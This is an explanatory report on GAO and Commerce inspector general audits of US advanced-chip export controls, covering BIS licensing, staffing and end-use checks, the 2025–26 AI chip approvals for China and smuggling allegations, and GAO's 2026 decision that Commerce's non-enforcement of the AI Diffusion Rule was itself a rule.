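# GAO audits of US chip export controls and the CHIPS Act

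## What GAO does and what it reported on the 2022 and 2023 chip rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US federal government on behalf of Congress. Since 2024 it has examined several times how the Department of Commerce handles advanced computer chips, including those that companies use to train and run AI systems. Commerce restricts the sale of such chips to China through export controls. It also spends the money that Congress set aside in the CHIPS Act of 2022, more than $50 billion over six years, on chip manufacturing and research in the United States. Commerce officials present the controls and the spending as two parts of one policy to limit a rival's access to the technology while building up domestic supply. GAO's findings on that policy depend heavily on what Congress asked and what kind of document GAO was writing.

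### Audits, recommendations and legal decisions

Government Executive (2025) reported that 95 percent of GAO's work comes from Congress, half through mandates, which are provisions in legislation that order a study, and half through requests from committee leaders. GAO receives more than 600 new mandates and requests each year. According to its 2017 protocols for dealing with Congress, a 1921 act lets it investigate any use of public money, and a 1970 act lets it evaluate the results of government programs run under existing law.

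A request begins as a letter to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. GAO generally accepts or declines within ten business days. If it accepts, it meets with the requester's staff to work out what they need to know. Designing the audit then takes about three months, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. The auditors collect documents, conduct interviews, check their facts with the audited agency at a closing conference, and send the agency a draft. The agency has up to 30 days to comment, and GAO prints the substance of the comments with its assessment of them. A requester may delay public release for up to 30 days, but GAO releases reports mandated by Congress immediately.

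According to GAO's *Recommendations*, about 60 percent of new GAO reports make recommendations, and agencies carry out roughly three quarters of those recommendations within four years. A recommendation stays open until GAO closes it as implemented or not implemented, so an open recommendation is one the agency has not yet carried out, whether or not it has agreed to.

GAO cannot force an agency to adopt its recommendations. The head of the agency must report to Congress in writing on what the agency has done or plans to do, within 180 days according to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), but the agency does not have to agree. Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) counts over 5,000 open recommendations, of which GAO ranks about 450 as priorities. GAO relies on Congress to act, and Congress can hold hearings on a finding, press the agency,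 change the law, or do nothing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit of US policy on selling chipmaking equipment to China, made three recommendations to Commerce, including that it assess how China's growing ability to make chips affected national security. In 2006 Commerce replied that it had started no such assessments and that industry had not requested any. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

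GAO's lawyers also issue legal decisions, which follow a separate set of protocols from audits (GAO, 2024). The general counsel's office writes to the agency for the facts and its legal position, usually allowing two to four weeks for a reply, and then decides what the law requires. It does not audit the facts the agency supplies. Neither the agency nor the requester sees a draft, and nobody can delay the release. One common subject is the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress and GAO before the rules take effect. Members of Congress can ask GAO whether something an agency issued counts as a rule. Commerce, for example, announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on worldwide exports of AI chips. In May 2026, GAO decided that this announcement was itself a rule, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported.

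### How export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Commerce, controls the export of dual-use items, which are products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Advanced chips are dual-use because the same kind of processor can support a medical diagnosis or a model of a nuclear explosion. BIS publishes a list of controlled items and the technical specifications that make each one subject to control. To send such an item to a restricted destination, a company needs an export license, which is government permission to ship it to a given foreign buyer for a given use. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, and a department that disagrees can escalate the case to successively higher interagency committees.

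BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign parties subject to extra export license requirements. A committee chaired by Commerce adds companies when it judges that they have acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. In October 2023, for instance, BIS added 13 Chinese companies involved in advanced chips.

BIS uses end-use checks to examine buyers directly. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) distinguishes pre-license checks from post-shipment verifications, which BIS makes after the goods have left. The audit is by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog separate from GAO.

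### The October 2022 and October 2023 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first chip rule on October 7, 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it justified the rule by citing China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The previous month, then National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had said that the United States, which had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, would now try to keep as large a lead as possible.

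GAO's December 2024 report on these rules, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (GAO-25-107386), groups the 2022 rule's controls by type. The most familiar type, the technical threshold, requires a license for a chip or machine whose specifications pass a set level. End-use controls require a license for items intended for a supercomputer in China, or for developing and producing advanced chips and the equipment that makes them.

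Other controls apply to people and to items made abroad. "US persons" are citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. They need a license for activities that could help produce advanced chips for military programs, even if they cannot find out the precise end use. BIS reasoned that the Chinese government's partnerships between the military and private companies make end uses hard to trace. Foreign direct product controls cover items made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology, so a chip can need a US license even if it has never been in the United States.

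Commerce reviews applications to export to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, with a presumption of denial. Applicants must provide enough evidence to overcome that presumption. The burden is heavy, but the policy is not a ban because BIS can approve individual cases.

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released two more rules, which revised the 2022 controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* covered advanced chips and supercomputers, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* covered chipmaking equipment.

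BIS issued all three as interim final rules. Ordinarily, an agency publishes a proposal and collects comments before making a rule binding, but an interim final rule can bind companies before the comment period ends. BIS told GAO that it did this partly to stop buyers from stockpiling chips and equipment while the government deliberated. The reasoning is plausible, but it is hard to say how well it worked. Chinese firms may have been able to stockpile anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that BIS takes time to develop controls, which may warn companies of what is coming, and that it has sometimes let certain sales continue after controls took effect.

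### What GAO found in December 2024

The report began with a January 23 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) in which Senators Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney asked GAO to study how effective the rules were in preventing China from acquiring advanced chips or developing the capacity to make them. They listed five subjects for analysis: BIS's progress, cooperation among US agencies, help from allies against smuggling and diversion, the allies' own controls, and private companies' compliance problems.

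GAO analyzed 145 public comments on the three rules and interviewed representatives of four companies in the advanced chip industry, one outside counsel whom companies had hired, and two industry associations. It identified ten kinds of compliance problems for companies from these comments and interviews.

| Problem | What commenters and interviewees told BIS or GAO |
|---|---|
| Breadth | The rules covered more technology than national security required and could hinder production of older chips |
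| Clarity | Companies could not tell what some control categories included, such as whether an appliance counted as a computer |
| Complexity | Engineers could come away from one provision with entirely different readings |
| Cost | Companies hired compliance staff and relied more on outside lawyers |
| Industry coordination | BIS consulted too little before October 2022 and answered questions late |
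| International coordination | Some partner countries adopted similar but not identical controls, and others adopted none |
| Time | BIS could enforce the rules before companies had studied them or commented |
| Lost business | Some companies stopped exporting until they understood what the rules allowed |
| Lost competitiveness | Foreign companies replaced American products, which may reduce the money for research |
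| Supply chains | Companies with thousands of suppliers found each one interpreting the rules for itself |

The report is useful for learning what companies complained about, but not for judging how large the problems were. GAO worked from BIS's summaries of the comments, so the agency under audit had already filtered much of the evidence. GAO doesn't say how many commenters raised each problem, and its interviewees disagreed about which mattered most. Two companies said that uneven controls abroad hurt makers of chipmaking equipment more than chip designers, because the equipment makers have rivals around the world who may not face the same restrictions. Most of the people who supplied this evidence had a commercial interest in looser rules. They could still be right that a definition is ambiguous, but lost sales to China are partly an intended effect of the rules.

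GAO also identified six kinds of action BIS took in response. BIS clarified the rules, explaining for example that it had not meant the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. It rewrote one control entry to make a chip's performance easier to calculate. It also posted answers to frequently asked questions, held briefings and seminars for industry, asked for feedback, and created three exceptions that let companies ship certain items without a license.

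The list is slightly overstated, because "engaged with industry" and "solicited feedback" both rest partly on the same consultation with an advisory committee of industry and government representatives. For the 2022 rule, that consultation took place before the rule was published and companies could complain about it. One of the exceptions, called Notified Advanced Computing, may have given companies less relief than its name suggests. A company notifies BIS that it wants to send certain chips to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and BIS has up to 25 days to say whether the company needs a license. BIS had received 66 of these applications. In an endnote, GAO reported that two of its interviewees said BIS had approved none of theirs.

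Some interviewees credited BIS with improving over time. They wanted it to return to proposing rules before enforcing them, but BIS officials replied that they might keep using interim final rules. GAO made no recommendations, and Commerce sent only technical comments.

GAO counts redesigning chips among the steps companies took to comply with the rules. BIS and an industry association told the auditors that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the thresholds so that they could keep exporting without a license. The Nvidia chips described by the Congressional Research Service are an example. The 2022 rule covered the A100 and H100, which Nvidia, the American chip designer, sold for AI work. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by reducing the speed at which the chips pass data to one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek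 used the H800 for its language model.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed of the connection between chips as a criterion. It instead required a license for any chip above either the existing performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is roughly processing power relative to the chip's area (National Law Review, 2023). The new rule covered the A800 and H800. The next month Nvidia announced three more chips for China, including the H20. BIS imposed a license requirement on the H20 in 2025 and approved its sale to China that summer, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

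Selling a chip below the threshold is lawful and counts as compliance. Such sales could still defeat the purpose of the rules, depending on how much useful computing China gets from the modified chips, which GAO did not try to measure. BIS officials told the auditors that companies were generally complying, citing the license applications they submitted in line with the rules. But the number of applications is little help in assessing sales of redesigned chips, which don't require an application, or smuggling, because smugglers don't apply.

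GAO says in its description of methods that it did not assess whether the rules achieved their objectives. The senators had asked for that assessment, but GAO describes its assignment as reporting on how BIS developed and implemented the rules and what companies were doing to comply. It does not explain the difference. GAO and the senators may have narrowed the question when they met to settle the scope, as GAO's protocols allow. GAO left enforcement and cooperation with foreign partners to a later report.

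GAO had been blunter two decades earlier. It reported on computer exports in 1998 (GAO 1998), and in *Export Controls* (2000) it called the controls on high-performance computers ineffective. Commerce required a license for a single machine above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but engineers were linking uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000. *Export Controls* (2002) found that the President had not adequately justified raising the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. In its April 2002 study of China's chip industry, GAO found that China's manufacturing lag behind the United States had shrunk from 7–10 years in 1986 to two years or less, and that US agencies had no sound analysis to support their practice of keeping China two generations behind. Commerce, Defense and State objected that this was not the goal of US policy, though twenty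 years later Sullivan described a very similar goal as the long-standing approach.

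## Licensing and enforcement: staff, information and checks

In its December 2024 report on the chip rules, GAO promised two more audits, one on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports in general and one on how it enforces the chip rules. GAO did the general audit at the request of Senate Minority Leader Charles Schumer and published it in June 2025 as *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (GAO-25-107431). It covers everything BIS licenses, from chips to firearms, and doesn't separate the chip cases from the rest. It therefore provides mostly indirect evidence about chips, although the same offices, databases and committees handle chip licenses.

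### Staff and workload

BIS's budget grew by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, roughly doubling before inflation and rising 52 percent after it. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585.

| Part of BIS | Positions, 2013 | Positions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (licensing and rule writing) | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services | 0 | 104 |
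| Other management | 15 | 16 |

More than half of the growth went to the communications technology office, which BIS set up to protect American networks and digital supply chains from foreign adversaries rather than to control exports. In January 2025, for example, BIS banned certain sales and imports of internet-connected cars containing Chinese or Russian components. The figures also include vacant posts. At the end of fiscal year 2024, BIS had 52 vacancies, including 14 in Export Administration and 19 in Export Enforcement.

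BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013, or about 114 for each position in Export Administration. In 2023 it processed 37,943, or about 174 per position, an increase of roughly half. The 2023 ratio is approximate because it uses the 2024 count of 218 positions.

Counts like these don't show how long each task takes or how many people it requires, so GAO does not conclude from them that BIS needs 50 percent more licensing officers. An application to send AI chips to a Chinese cloud company presumably takes longer to review than one for a rifle scope, and some of the growth came from firearms and related items, which the State Department transferred to Commerce in March 2020. Export Administration's staff also write regulations and work with foreign governments. Among their other tasks, requests to classify items fell by a third, and reviews of which agency has jurisdiction over an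 item fell by 84 percent.

GAO criticizes the lack of planning. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets for 2018 through 2022. BIS stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time GAO asked. BIS officials said they planned one year at a time because the budget was too volatile to forecast further ahead. They gave GAO no analysis showing how they chose the number of positions to request each year.

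In March 2024 Commerce produced a document that BIS called a workload assessment, which identified a need for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS said its numbers came from a staffing model but didn't give GAO the model. GAO left the numbers out of its report because BIS described them as highly preliminary. The audit therefore can't establish that BIS has too few people, though that may well be true.

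### How reviewers lose information

BIS processes each application in an unclassified database called CUESS. It then refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State through USXPORTS, a classified system that belongs to Defense. Each department can recommend that BIS approve the application, deny it, or return it because it is incomplete or contains errors. It can also propose license conditions, which are restrictions written into an approved license, such as a limit on who may use the item. The departments may choose not to review some types of application.

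If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which a Commerce appointee chairs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's nonproliferation center send non-voting members. A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board where the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, and finally to the President. BIS records the outcome and issues the license if the application is approved.

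Reviewers often have trouble finding out whether they can trust the buyer. BIS writes Bona Fides Information Reports, which assess the risk that a foreign company will misuse the goods or divert them to someone else. It stores these reports on a classified website and doesn't upload them to USXPORTS. Defense and Energy officials told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could open the site, and that requesting access for more people took time. Energy officials added that they don't always know a report exists.

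BIS also emails relevant information to the departments before they meet to discuss a disputed application. Officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denying an application in order to trigger dispute resolution, because all the parties then received more information. They considered this a potentially wasteful way to get documents. GAO doesn't say how often it happened. If it was common, a count of recommended denials would overstate how often the departments actually opposed an export.

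Defense officials said the government had intended USXPORTS to be the official licensing database for every agency, but BIS still does its own work in CUESS. BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything reviewers need. It suggested modifying CUESS so that documents could pass into USXPORTS, or building a classified portal for all reviewers, but said that any new functions in USXPORTS were up to Defense. BIS requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernizing its systems, but Congress then funded BIS for the rest of that year at the 2024 level. The arrangement GAO describes falls well short of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which states that the system should allow "seamless access" to export control information among the agencies concerned.

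### The dispute over seven licenses

Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses without consulting them. The Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions through dispute resolution. Defense learned of the removals when its reviewers looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and other countries. GAO doesn't say whether any of the licenses covered chips.

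BIS disputed part of this, saying that it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of the seven licenses. It said that it had removed conditions from three others that repeated assurances the exporter had already given. From the remaining two, it had removed conditions about items or end uses that the exporter hadn't requested or that didn't apply to the transaction. BIS based the removals on a memorandum it had sent to the departments in November 2014. The memorandum introduced a standard opening statement for every license, so that reviewers would no longer need to restate existing regulations as conditions.

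If BIS's description is accurate, the removals may have made little difference to what the exporters could do, but it is hard to tell because GAO doesn't print the conditions. The explanation also doesn't justify leaving the other departments out. Defense officials said the leaders of both agencies agreed the memorandum didn't allow BIS to remove conditions on its own. They also called the memorandum outdated and said it was unclear whether the departments had ever accepted its terms.

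BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing such conditions and to send them to dispute resolution. GAO doubted that this would solve the problem, because in the seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after dispute resolution was over. GAO describes no systematic search for other cases, so these seven are weak evidence of how common the practice was among the tens of thousands of applications BIS processes each year.

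GAO also did not examine whether BIS approved exports it should have refused. The Commerce inspector general came closer to that question in a report summarized in *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, an article from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. According to the article, the inspector general found that BIS's approval process was adequate for reducing the risk of inappropriate approvals that could help China's military, but that BIS had not minimized the risk of unauthorized releases of controlled technology and software to China. A process can have the flaws GAO found and still stop most bad applications, especially if reviewers are willing to recommend denial when they lack information.

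### Four recommendations, all still open

GAO recommended that Commerce have BIS:

- develop a long-term workforce plan
- work with Defense, Energy and State to give them access to all relevant information on each application
- consult those departments before changing conditions they had recommended
- reach agreement with them on written guidance for using conditions

Commerce agreed with all four recommendations, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to them. The 180-day deadline for reporting to Congress on them passed the same month. GAO still considers them valid, and all four remained open in October 2026. GAO has marked only the workforce plan as a priority, and Commerce had no updates on it in May 2026. Commerce could be making some of these changes without telling GAO, but GAO has recorded none.

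The priority label may not add much pressure. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, counts eight priorities among the department's 130 open recommendations. One is new since the previous letter in May 2025, but GAO doesn't name it. It is probably the workforce plan, because GAO published the audit a month after that earlier letter. In the July letter, GAO asks Lutnick to pay personal attention to the census and the protection of personal data, and doesn't mention export controls. Commerce has implemented 73 percent of GAO's recommendations, close to the government-wide rate of 77 percent, so its refusal to engage with this audit looks unusual.

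### Checking what happens to exports

After BIS approves a license, it relies mainly on end-use checks to find out whether the buyer is using the goods as promised. GAO reports that BIS conducted 1,509 of these checks in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013. The totals combine pre-license and post-shipment checks for all countries and all kinds of goods, so they don't show how often BIS looked for chips in China. In a February 2025 audit of firearms exports (GAO-25-106849), GAO found that staffing gaps, limited training, potentially conflicting duties and insufficient data hampered Commerce's end-use monitoring.

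In December 2024, GAO promised an enforcement audit, which would be the natural place for figures on chips. GAO does not appear to have published the audit as of early December 2026.

The closest substitute is a June 2026 audit (OIG-26-021-A) by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which covers enforcement in China and Hong Kong but not chips specifically. It concentrates on post-shipment checks. BIS specialists use shipping records, license records and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments, and export control officers then visit the buyers. The specialists rate each result as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate. An unfavorable rating should lead to a preliminary investigation. An unfavorable or unverified rating should also put the buyer on a watch list,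 so that BIS screens its future licenses more carefully.

The auditors obtained records of all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong from October 2019 through September 2024 and interviewed the staff responsible. They found 99 checks still open in BIS's case management system. BIS had never conducted 23 of them, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. It had conducted most of the other 76 but had not closed them on time. Specialists are supposed to submit a favorable result to a supervisor within 10 days and an unfavorable or unverified one within 5 days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

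In 13 cases BIS had not put Chinese parties on the watch list despite an unfavorable or unverified result, and in 5 cases it had not opened a preliminary investigation. Those parties could have continued to receive American goods without the extra screening. The case management system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS then added the parties in the 13 cases to the watch list, opened investigations, or did both.

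The inspector general also notes that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. The share is in fact far smaller, since BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports over the five years, or roughly one in 14,600. However, the total includes ordinary commercial goods that generally need no license. The audit doesn't report the share of controlled goods that BIS checked, which would be more useful.

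The number of checks rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. The audit doesn't explain the increase, but one possible reason is a rule that GAO mentions in an endnote. In October 2022, BIS made it possible to put a company on the Entity List if its government persistently failed to cooperate with checks, which gave China a reason to let officers in.

BIS accepted the inspector general's two recommendations, which were to have supervisors monitor every check from approval to closure and report the results to the head of enforcement. But it objected to the finding that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China and Hong Kong, arguing that end-use checks were only one part of its enforcement work. The objection is partly fair, because the audit didn't cover criminal investigations or seizures of shipments. The inspector general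 replied that the checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers haven't diverted the goods.

### Chip licenses and smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

GAO's workload figures end in 2023 and the inspector general's sample ends in September 2024, so both predate a large change in licensing. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of license applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the applications covered 3.4 million AI chips for China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales.

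EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped." The records don't show how many chips arrived. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

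In 2024 GAO described a presumption of denial for applications to export to China. Approvals on this scale suggest that Commerce has since relaxed it. That makes GAO's open recommendations more important, because license conditions and later inspections matter more when Commerce permits most sales than when it refuses them. The audits can't show whether Defense, Energy and State had all the relevant information about these buyers, or whether BIS kept the conditions they proposed. If the chips ship, BIS will also have many more high-value goods to track in China. In fiscal year 2024 it selected only 174 shipments of any kind to China and Hong Kong for checks.

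The figures in both audits also end before 2025, the year at issue in recent allegations about smuggling cases. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), published in November, former officials alleged that the Commerce Department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on December 3, insiders alleged that Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and investigators became so frustrated that they began sending cases to the FBI.

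Political Wire's summary includes no response from Commerce. In its May 2026 letter to the inspector general, BIS had said the administration was taking "robust action" to fix its predecessor's weaknesses in export enforcement. The allegations, if true, would contradict that, and better staffing plans and databases would not solve the alleged problem. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

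## Whether a decision not to enforce a rule is itself a rule

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, GAO's lawyers decided that this announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress before acting on it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the press release

Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decision B-337935, the rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the model weights of the most advanced AI models. Model weights are the numerical parameters inside a model, and Commerce had not controlled them before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a second aim,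 giving access to buyers and countries willing to accept certain security measures. The rule also created new license exceptions. Companies had to comply with most of it from May 15, 2025, and with the rest from January 15, 2026.

Two days before the first deadline, Commerce published a press release that called the AI Diffusion Rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported at the time that Commerce also said it would publish a regulation formally rescinding the rule and issue a replacement "in the future." The web version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. The difference mattered later, when Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and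 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO on November 19, 2025, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. GAO wrote to Commerce in December, received the department's legal arguments on January 30, 2026, and issued its decision on May 12.

### What the Congressional Review Act requires

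After an agency submits a rule, as the act requires, Congress has 60 days to use special procedures for passing a resolution of disapproval. If the President signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule has no force. Pillsbury adds that the agency then can't issue another rule in "substantially the same form."

The act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make regulations. A rule is an agency statement, applying generally or to particular parties, that has future effect and either carries out, interprets or sets law or policy, or describes how the agency is organized and operates. The definition is broad enough to include a press release. The Congressional Review Act then exempts three kinds of rules:

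- rules that apply to particular parties
- rules about an agency's management or personnel
- rules about an agency's organization, procedure or practice that don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders

### GAO's argument and Commerce's objections

GAO first had to establish that the press release was an agency statement, and not just Commerce passing on a presidential decision, because export control law gives its powers to the President. GAO reasoned that it was an agency statement because the same law directs the President to act mainly through Commerce, and Commerce had used its own authority.

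The next two elements were easier to establish. The policy was general because it applied to everyone subject to the AI Diffusion Rule, and it had future effect because it set out what Commerce would do from then on rather than judging companies' past conduct. It also implemented policy, because an agency does that when it changes how it will use its discretion. Commerce itself had presented the move as a break with the previous administration.

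Commerce's main objection was that the press release was not a final action. The department relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington applied the test that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Commerce said that it had taken only a first step toward new regulations, and that the rest of the announcement merely told the public how it planned to use its enforcement discretion.

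GAO replied that the *Soundboard* test determines when a private party can challenge an agency in court, not when Congress can review a rule. But GAO has its own way of separating preliminary steps from final ones. In 2024 it decided that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute had asked for comments and planned to revise the draft. In another 2024 decision, it rejected Commerce's argument that a notice inviting funding applications was only preliminary, because Commerce had already settled the process and criteria, even though it still had to decide on each application.

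GAO therefore considered the two parts of the press release separately. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not ready for review, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule. But GAO concluded that the order to enforcement staff was final, even though the decision on repeal was not. Commerce had not proposed the order, asked for comments on it or described it as a draft, and could point to no procedure that might still change it. Commerce had also described the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements in the past tense.

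This seems right, though GAO's approach is closer to *Soundboard* than GAO admits. Asking whether Commerce had made up its mind is roughly the first half of the court's test. The second half might have been harder for GAO, because the text of the regulation had not changed. GAO dealt with a similar problem under the third exemption.

### Testing the distinction on GAO's earlier decisions

The first two exemptions did not apply because the policy named no particular company and was mainly about relief for industry rather than internal management. GAO accepted that the announcement was partly about agency practice, so the outcome depended on whether it substantially affected parties outside the agency. Commerce compared the announcement to two immigration policies that GAO had found exempt. GAO preferred a comparison with credit unions and also discussed a pause in student loan penalties.

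| Agency action | GAO's decision | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department adopted a "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting illegal entry | Exempt, 2018 | Illegal entry was already an offense, and only the use of prosecutors changed |
| The Department of Homeland Security ended the Migrant Protection Protocols, under which some migrants waited in Mexico for their hearings | Exempt, 2023 | The change affected where people waited, not whether the law let them stay |
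| The Education Department held off penalties for missed student loan payments for 12 months, a period it called the "On-Ramp" | Exempt, 2024 | Payments were still due and interest still accrued |
| The National Credit Union Administration stopped requiring certain credit unions to report income from overdraft and similar fees | Covered by the act, 2026 | The change removed a duty and encouraged credit unions to change how they operated |

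Commerce's comparison has some force. GAO exempted the immigration policies because the underlying law stayed the same, and the AI Diffusion Rule stayed the same too. Commerce's policy and zero tolerance were both blanket policies, so breadth doesn't distinguish them. The better distinction is how each policy affected people's duties. Crossing the border illegally was against the law both before and after the Justice Department's memo, but after the press release, an exporter who needed a license under the AI Diffusion Rule could act as though the requirement did not exist.

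Who created the duty probably also matters, although GAO doesn't rest its decision on this. Congress wrote the immigration laws, and an agency can't repeal them by changing its priorities, but Commerce wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. If Commerce could nullify its own regulations by press release, it would seldom need to repeal one formally, and Congress would lose its chance to review the repeal.

The student loan case is the hardest to reconcile with the decision. The Education Department also told a whole class of borrowers that they would not face the usual penalties, and many presumably took that as permission to stop paying. GAO notes that the relief was temporary, that the department told borrowers to pay if they could, and that those who didn't pay got no credit toward loan forgiveness. Commerce set no end date and no consequence for ignoring its rule. These differences are real, but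 they are a matter of degree. A one-year pause in enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, with a reminder that companies should still apply for licenses, might have been exempt.

The credit union case is closer, but also imperfect, because that agency withdrew its reporting requirement while Commerce left its rule in place. Commerce helped GAO overcome this difference by telling it that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties." That statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy did not substantially affect outsiders.

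### What the decision changed

GAO's decision did not oblige anyone to start enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Holland & Knight lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected it to have limited practical impact because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a license requirement. They thought it had mostly added to the confusion.

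Pillsbury advised exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that had shipped chips without a license since May 2025 could argue that it had relied on the press release. This administration was unlikely to prosecute it, but the next one will take office before the five years are up.

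BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress when GAO ruled, and Pillsbury found no indication of whether it would. Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. Once BIS submits a policy as a rule, members of Congress can introduce a resolution to disapprove it. BIS did submit its one-year suspension of a rule extending controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. In March 2026 Warren and ten other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) to disapprove that suspension. Such resolutions are unlikely to succeed because the President would normally have to sign a measure overturning his own administration's policy, but they can force senators to take a position.

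### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The press release also raised doubts about a license requirement older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Since November 2023, companies had needed a license to send advanced chips to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applied wherever the buyer itself was located, so it covered shipments to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example.

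The law firm Crowell & Moring explains how this became uncertain. BIS originally put the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad in section 744.23 of the export regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering chips in what BIS calls the ".a" categories to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. BIS then said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If that meant applying the regulations as they stood before the rule, Chinese-owned buyers abroad still needed licenses. If it meant ignoring what the rule had put in section 742.6, BIS had no requirement left to enforce against those buyers for the ".a" chips, because section 744.23 no longer covered those chips.

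On Friday, May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS issued guidance that Sunday. It said the requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the non-enforcement policy did not cover chips going to companies based in China or the other listed places, or to their subsidiaries. BIS also said that "bona fide" data center operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice, as Rosenbaum and Levitt note, but it did not define "bona fide."

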